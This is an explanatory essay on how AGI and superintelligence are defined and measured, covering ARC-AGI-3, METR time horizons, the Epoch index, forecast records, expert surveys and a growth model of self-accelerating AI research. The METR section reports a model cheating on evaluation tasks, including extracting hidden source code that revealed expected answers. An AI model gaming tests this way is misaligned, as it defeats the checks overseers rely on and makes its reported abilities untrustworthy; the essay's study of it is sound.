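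Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a system must explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals without instructions, and plan its actions. Humans generally score close to 100%. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model retains between moves.

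ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

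Which score to use depends on the question. Comparing models requires keeping everything else the same, so 62.7% should be compared with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The adapter is better for testing what OpenAI's whole product can do, since a human player doesn't lose a train of thought after every move. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems for a similar reason, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more critical of such aids, calling it a "capability contortion" when engineers use a long working memory to compensate for missing long-term memory, because this can conceal the weakness.

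However, TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled its scores. The model had also improved, and tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so the harness alone is unlikely to account for 99.9%.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This measures how efficiently Astra learns within a game, which is only part of Chollet's definition. His definition also accounts for prior knowledge and experience, and a model starts its first game after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The action count excludes that training, so it doesn't measure how efficiently the system became able to learn the games.

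ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence to say so. This is consistent with ARC Prize having used low scores as evidence that earlier systems were not AGI. People can learn unfamiliar games, so a system that can't lacks part of human cognition. But a system may learn such games and still lack other parts, such as the ability to remember last week's conversation or understand what a colleague wants.

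### Work, money and dates

Economic definitions classify a system by the work it can do, without first settling what intelligence is. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see an advantage in using economic value as a yardstick, but object that it may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. They also object that a system can be capable of a job and still earn nothing because the law or its customers won't let it work. They would prefer to measure what a system could do, so that a new licensing rule couldn't change whether it counts as AGI.

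Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is much harder to meet than one that covers most occupations, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI.

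Definitions like these change the dates forecasters give. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam and learn an old video game. To count as the first general AI system, it has to pass a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions across many academic subjects, write programs and assemble a model car.

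Forecasters on the same website gave dates four years apart, so a journalist could accurately report that Metaculus forecasters expect general AI in 2028, or that they expect it in 2032. The later date also depends on robotics because of the model car task, so a breakthrough in robot hands could bring it forward without any improvement in cognitive ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date is 2050 if AGI arrives this century, may be more pessimistic than Metaculus forecasters, but they are also predicting something harder.

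A hypothetical system shows how far the definitions diverge. It outperforms 95% of professionals in every desk job and works without supervision if each assignment comes with full written instructions. It has no robot body and forgets everything when an assignment ends.

| Definition | Is this system AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Arguably, at the Expert level | It beats 90% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, but they also require learning and don't specify how long a new skill must last |
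| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Without long-term memory storage it can't score above 90% |
| Chollet | No yes-or-no answer | One would need to know how much experience each skill took |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if desk jobs make up most valuable work | It is autonomous and outperforms people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | It exceeds the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
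| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | No | It can't assemble the model car |

### Measuring superintelligence

Human performance gives these definitions a reference point, but it is less useful for measuring machines far above it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that needs no human comparison. It scores an agent π by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

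Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment that gives out rewards, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, on a scale with a fixed maximum. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, compared with about one in a million for 20 bits.

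This measure avoids most arguments about which tasks to include, but nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program that describes each one. It also weights environments by simplicity, not importance, so a basic grid game counts for vastly more than running a hospital. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the sum could be restricted to tasks people care about, but many of the theory's mathematical guarantees would then no longer hold. The paper uses the measure only as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum, on which the thresholds can be approximate.

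Their own definitions again use human comparisons. They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large organisations of human experts on virtually all tasks. They illustrate the ASI standard with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable. Without a limit on tools, the experts could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them.

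This definition is much stricter than those others use. Morris and colleagues call a general system superintelligent if it outperforms every individual human. Hutter uses the word for anything above human level, and "hyper-intelligent" for machines incomprehensibly beyond it. A system slightly better than the best specialist in each field would be superintelligent by either of these definitions, but not by that of Genewein and colleagues. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence will follow AGI in two years or twenty may therefore mean different things by "superintelligence".

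Genewein and colleagues describe a definite comparison, but nobody can run it in full because the baseline would require hiring 30,000 experts for a decade. The history of research offers a partial substitute. If specialists have failed to solve a problem for decades and a system solves it, the system has outperformed a research field on that problem. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did this with the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a few such results, though good evidence about particular problems, are poor evidence about "virtually all tasks".

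### A scale of terms is not a mechanism

AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence form a scale, and forecasters need separate evidence that systems at a given level exist, that they tend to develop into systems at the next level, and that the change takes a given time. Astronomers sometimes use a similar scale, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Its levels are clear enough, but no one treats it as evidence that a galaxy-wide civilisation exists, that star-wide ones tend to become galaxy-wide, or that the change takes a million years.

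Theorists have precisely defined an agent at the top of the scale, AIXI, which maximises Legg and Hutter's score, but they know it is incomputable. Genewein and colleagues note that more powerful systems can only approximate it from below. A superintelligence in their sense would be far less capable than AIXI and may well be possible, but the evidence for that would have to come from facts about computers and cognition rather than from a definition.

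The order of the terms on the scale also doesn't establish an order of events. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and produce much more advanced systems. They distinguish it from AGI and say that some strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Self-Improving AI" two levels below full AGI. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside building larger systems, finding new methods and combining many AI agents. These routes are proposed mechanisms, and each could turn out to be slow or blocked. None of them follows from the definitions of AGI and superintelligence, which also don't specify how many years the transition would take.

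A definition can most easily conceal a missing argument when it covers self-improvement. Good inferred from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine that it could design better machines. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define ultraintelligence as AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture, which makes the claim that an ultraintelligent machine can improve itself true by definition.

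Suppose engineers build a machine that is far better than people at every mental task they can test, but all its attempts to redesign itself fail. This would count against Good's inference, because the machine would seem to satisfy his definition without having the consequence he drew from it. Under El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's definition, the machine would not be ultraintelligent, so the failure wouldn't contradict any of their claims. The empirical question would then be whether machines that surpass people tend to become ultraintelligent, and the definition provides no evidence about that. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane don't use it to argue for an intelligence explosion, and they write that no present architecture shows autonomous self-improvement.

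Other writers build self-improvement into AGI itself. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves its highest level for systems that can evolve without human intervention, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) attaches the label "AGI" to sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Anyone may define a word this way, but it becomes misleading when an argument changes definitions halfway through:

1. This system matches the median adult on most cognitive tasks, so it is AGI.
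2. AGI can improve itself without human help.
3. So this system can improve itself without human help.

Line 1 uses "AGI" as Genewein and colleagues do, and line 2 uses it as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* does. Each line can be true under its own definition, but together they don't support the conclusion. Replacing "AGI" with the full definition in each line exposes the mistake, and the same substitution is useful for checking any forecast that moves quickly from one stage to the next.

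A definition that includes self-improvement can still be testable if it states how to measure that improvement. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* measures it with κ, the rate at which a system gains capability per unit of resources. A system counts as self-improving only if κ stays above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, among other conditions. The next level requires κ to reach a threshold in several domains, which the evaluators publish before the audit begins. But a week of positive κ in one domain would not establish an intelligence explosion, since the gains could stop in the second week.

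The distinctions are still useful, as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane themselves say, and the best reason is that separate terms allow separate predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to AGI by 2035, on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and a 60% chance to superintelligence within five years of it, on Genewein and colleagues' definition. If AGI arrives in 2033 and the best systems of 2038 still can't match a large research organisation, the first prediction has done well and the second badly. A forecaster who had predicted only that "advanced AI will take off in the 2030s" could claim success whether or not superintelligence had arrived.

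## Testing whether capabilities will keep improving

Forecasters can test a prediction about next year's AI systems once that year is over. They choose a measure, fit a trend to the results available on some date, write down what the trend implies for a later date, and then compare that with what happened. They have to choose the measure first, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can almost always find one that moved in the expected direction.

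The best-known measure for this purpose is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### How METR builds a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

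METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

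Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of exactly one half. A system with a horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.86 should pass about 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 28% at sixteen-hour tasks.

A system's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. The human times are also for people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

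The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to calculate a horizon. The method therefore does not force the results onto an exponential curve.

### Comparing the trend with later systems

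In the first test of the 207-day trend, within the year, growth continued but was much faster than forecast. The trend implied growth of about 2.5 times over nine months. In January 2026 one of the lead researchers, writing for METR (2026), put the actual growth since the paper at about sixfold.

That same month, METR (2026) released a new version of the test with 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days if the trend line started in 2019, 131 days if it started in 2023, and 89 days if it started in 2024. Forecasters using the new data therefore still had to choose between growth rates that differed by about a factor of two.

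These figures make a fair test because METR published them on 29 January 2026, before the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. The best system in METR's table was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes and was released on 24 November 2025, 73 days before Opus 4.6.

- With an 89-day doubling time, the prediction is 320 × 2^(73/89), or about 565 minutes (9.4 hours).
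- With a 196-day doubling time, it is 320 × 2^(73/196), or about 414 minutes (6.9 hours).

The measured value was 11 hours 59 minutes, above both predictions. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent systems, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 doesn't, so a like-for-like comparison would show an even larger jump.

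The measurement of 11 hours 59 minutes is good evidence against a stall and weak evidence about the speed of progress. If measured values scatter around the true one by about a factor of two in either direction, a spread common in METR's intervals, this result is about 2.8 times as probable under the 89-day trend as under the 196-day trend, and about 12 times as probable as if progress had stopped at Opus 4.5.

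Even that depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a system on them. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only the private tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate. But with the lower value, the slow trend fits slightly better than the fast one, and neither fits much better than no progress, with all the ratios below 1.5.

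Comparing only two systems is also risky because the result can depend on which two are chosen. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 138 to 173 minutes, a 25% gain, when even the slow trend implied 44%. METR called this an on-trend improvement, which was reasonable given an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Opus 4.5 followed five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, more than twice GPT-5's. Someone could therefore have claimed either a slowdown or a boom by choosing which of the two later systems to compare with GPT-5. A trend fitted to a dozen systems is much harder to manipulate in this way.

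### Where the measurements stop working

METR's intervals are wide mainly because it has few tasks and they vary a lot. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a different sample of tasks would give a different horizon. METR estimates this effect by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and recalculating the horizon. The resulting error is largely shared across systems, because an easy sample raises every score, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single point on it.

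The shortage is worst among the longest tasks. The new version has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them. It estimated the length of the rest, and thinks about 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the best systems. METR's rough correction for errors in task length lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

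The fitted curve also becomes sensitive to changes in the data near the end of the range. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under fifteen minutes, better than its real result, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people from its own circles. Both objections matter more for what a horizon means than for whether it is growing. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too high, but the doubling time would stay the same. Forecast dates would move later by 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at the fast rate and 21 at the slow one. An error that grew with task length would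 matter more because it would distort the trend, and such an error is possible because the times for the long tasks are estimates.

By May 2026, AI systems had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced three estimates of its time horizon, which differ in how they treat the model's attempts to cheat. METR had caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270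 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is nearly six years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

The table extends both trends from Opus 4.5 to the later evaluations. For Mythos Preview, it uses the end of March 2026, the month METR evaluated it, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, it uses the date of METR's report.

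| System | 196-day doubling | 89-day doubling | METR's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 6.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (end of March) | 8.4 hours | 14.3 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (26 June) | 11.4 hours | 28.2 hours | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |

The strict value for GPT-5.6 Sol lies almost exactly on the slow trend, but its interval also includes the fast one. These tasks can't show whether horizons kept doubling every three months after the spring of 2026.

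### Extrapolating to a month of work

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours. That is about 31 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, or almost five doublings. The horizon would reach a month in February 2027 on the fast trend and in July 2028 on the slow one. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead moves those dates to January 2027 and February 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects of several months by mid-2028.

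This kind of arithmetic assumes that a doubling represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and comparing those estimates with how long people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

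They don't dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated a general ability score for each system, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So ability on these tasks does seem to have risen steadily. The conversion of ability into hours is less certain, and nobody has the data to make it for tasks longer than a day. Month-long tasks might be far harder for AI than day-long ones, or barely harder at all.

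The prediction of a month-long horizon is testable in principle, but the test would take many hours of human work, and someone would have to build it before the predicted date. METR typically gets about four people to attempt a task, so one month-long task would need some 670 hours of skilled work. Four such tasks would take more time than the 2,529 hours of timed human attempts in the original study.

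Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons in science questions, mathematics and software doubled every two to six months, from different starting levels. In some fields, the time a person needs for a task isn't a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video-understanding tasks, where it was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

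### A second measure of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses the same family of statistical methods as educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Because the index doesn't convert ability into human time, it can include very different tests and doesn't need anyone to time a month-long project. But a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work, so the score is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note.

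In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted the best scores up to December 2025 and found that they had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Another test is to compare these trends with a later score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months later, the best score would be about 166 if the recent trend had continued, about 158 if growth had returned to the older trend, and 150 if progress had stopped. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

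This test separates the rival predictions better than the Opus 4.6 test did. They are eight points apart, while Epoch's figure for an older model, o1, changed by only 0.4 points between editions of its tables. The result supports continued improvement at the faster pace through September 2026, but it doesn't show a further acceleration, since Astra is only a point above the line.

A steady gain in index points and a steady doubling of time horizons may also be the same trend on two scales. METR's time horizons grow roughly exponentially with Nguyen and Fithian's ability score, so if ability rises linearly over time, horizons double at regular intervals. "Exponential" and "linear" may therefore both be accurate descriptions of AI progress, depending on the measure.

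### Exponential or S-curve?

Successful predictions so far don't show that the trend will last, because an S-curve looks almost exponential at first. Its growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of the exponential rate. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161. A slowdown to 90% would lengthen the doubling time to 146 days, which is within that interval. Horizons could therefore already be a tenth of the way to their ceiling, with only about three doublings left, without the slowdown being detectable in METR's data.

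Estimating the ceiling from the data is even less reliable. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours. If growth is at 99% of the exponential rate, the ceiling is 1,200 hours, and at 98% it is 600. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate, far smaller than any real study could detect, can halve or double the estimated ceiling. METR cites this sensitivity and the lack of any sign of a slowdown as its reasons for not fitting an S-curve.

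In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They found that growth had passed its inflection point, where an S-curve is steepest and has reached half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. The best time horizons around then were between 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

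The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon several times the ceiling. Even the horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes from the private tasks is about twice the ceiling. The fit probably failed because it minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR had used the logarithm of the horizon. The whole rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is only a few minutes, so it had little effect on the fit, and the last few systems determined the curve.

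Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. As the first curve levels off, the second drives the growth, and their product can look exponential for years.

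They prove a simplified version for *k* S-curves whose inflection points are α apart. Between the first inflection and the last, the product is roughly exp(−(α/2)(*k* − *x*/α)²), where *x* is time. Its growth rate is *k* − *x*/α, which falls steadily to zero as the last curve levels off. In METR's data the growth rate rose after 2024, so a product of equally steep curves doesn't fit well. The version they fitted to the data avoids this problem because it lets reasoning improve more steeply than the underlying models did.

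In that version, the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so Opus 4.6's result isn't evidence against it. The results that could decide between the two come from the second half of 2026, when METR's tasks are too short to measure the best systems. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch index is evidence against a sudden stop that summer, but two months of data can't rule out a gradual one.

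An older dispute, between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, took the same form. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his answer as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, whose combined path stays exponential. Modis, a specialist in fitting S-curves, replied that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of such a curve for an exponential. But Modis also underestimated a ceiling when he fitted an S-curve to the early growth in internet use, and the number of users later passed his projected limit.

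Modis's projection failed, but his general point still holds, because internet use does have a ceiling, if only the number of people alive. He had no way to find that ceiling from early data. Kurzweil's cascade has the opposite weakness, because a believer can explain any plateau by saying that the next curve hasn't started yet. Kurzweil could make the claim testable by saying how long a gap between curves would refute it.

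Kurzweil agrees with Ge and colleagues that past growth came from a succession of technologies, but they disagree about whether another will arrive in time. Answering that question requires evidence about particular methods that researchers are working on, and about whether those methods keep producing gains as developers spend more on them. Fitting curves to the existing results cannot provide this evidence.

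### The record of dated forecasts

People have been extrapolating technological progress to a climax for more than a century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal production doubled to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it did not. Fisher and Severini count him among the forerunners of the Singularity movement.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. One standard measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the event doesn't happen, a probability just above 50% scores just above 0.25, about the same as a forecast of 50%. The penalty for Good's error is moderate because he didn't claim high confidence.

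In 1993, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without any system that most people would call superhuman in every domain. His safer expectation, that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, was correct, and the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

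*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes in detail how AI systems could take over AI research and far surpass people within a few years. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, two years of events in the scenario would take three. Although the group graded its own predictions, it had published numbers that anyone could check, and it reported a result that counted against its forecast.

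Other forecasters have predicted too little progress. The simple S-curve of Ge and colleagues failed within weeks, and METR's own 207-day trend was too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts to predict scores on tests such as LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

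These errors follow a pattern, though it rests on a handful of well-known cases. Forecasts of superhuman machines have set dates that were too early, while forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead have more often been too low. If the tests omit much of what superintelligence requires, systems can improve on them faster than experts expect and still be further from superintelligence than enthusiasts expect. Someone's good record on benchmark forecasts is therefore a reason to trust their next one, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for superintelligence.

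### What surveys can show

A survey measures what people believe, and whether those beliefs are evidence about AI depends on what the respondents know and on who replied. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Across all four groups, the median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of such machines existing was 2040.

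| Group | Share who replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29% | 2050 |

Three of the four groups gave dates close to 2050. The overall figure is ten years earlier because people at the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. They also thought it 90% likely that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of such machines, compared with 50% among the most-cited researchers. The combined results therefore mostly reflect the views of one enthusiastic group. There may be a similar bias within each group, since researchers who found the question silly had little reason to reply.

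The median year the respondents gave for a 10% chance was 2022. That year passed without machines of the kind described, but this is hardly evidence against the forecast, which left a 90% chance that they would not exist by then.

Older polls have had more time to be tested. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Some 17% said in twenty years and 19% said in fifty, and both periods have passed. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those voting said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that they never would. Six years later, polling at the AGI conferences produced a median forecast of 2040. The wording and the audience had both changed, and new evidence alone seems unlikely to explain such a large shift in opinion.

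Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. The median forecast in their own survey was 27 years away. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, which was 24 years away. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, their chance of AGI by then is about 40%. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it shows that a headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

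These answers also come from people who the institute believes are underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though nobody can calculate by how much, because the experts might be right that high scores leave much of the work undone. Surveys are most useful when the same people answer the same precisely worded questions every year and some of those questions resolve soon. The near-term answers can then show who forecasts well, and a shift in the long-term answers reflects changes of opinion rather than changes in who was surveyed.

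## Estimating whether AI research could accelerate itself

Extrapolating AI progress assumes that its past drivers will keep working in much the same way. Until recently, those drivers were human researchers and a growing stock of computers. If AI systems take over the research, every improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce, and the past trend may no longer be a guide. Economists have a standard model of how research produces progress. Substituting AI systems for human researchers in that model gives a condition for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better software compresses years of AI progress into months or less without any added hardware.

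### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't tackle every problem at once. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

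Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the workforce stays the same size and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. Thorstad cites this pattern for drugs and computer chips, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) also reports it in agriculture.

*A* grows at a constant rate only if *E*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, which means that *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles. In a period of steady growth, one can therefore estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labour.

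As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Full automation ties it to *A*. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same hardware can run twice as many of them, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate then becomes

*c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where *c* is a constant. If *r* is above 1, λ exceeds β and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays steady. If *r* is below 1, growth fades even though AI does all the research. With *r* at 0.5, for example, doubling the AI workforce yields only half a doubling of software quality, so the next workforce is only 41% larger.

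The link between *A* and *E* is clearest when improvements make AI cheaper to run. When they make AI more capable instead, someone has to decide how many extra researchers a given gain is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the number rises in proportion to the gain, which they admit is questionable.

### How fast the loop could run

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. These values are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace.

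- The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before: 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on.
- The growth rate has risen tenfold after log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
- Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software will reach computational and physical limits.

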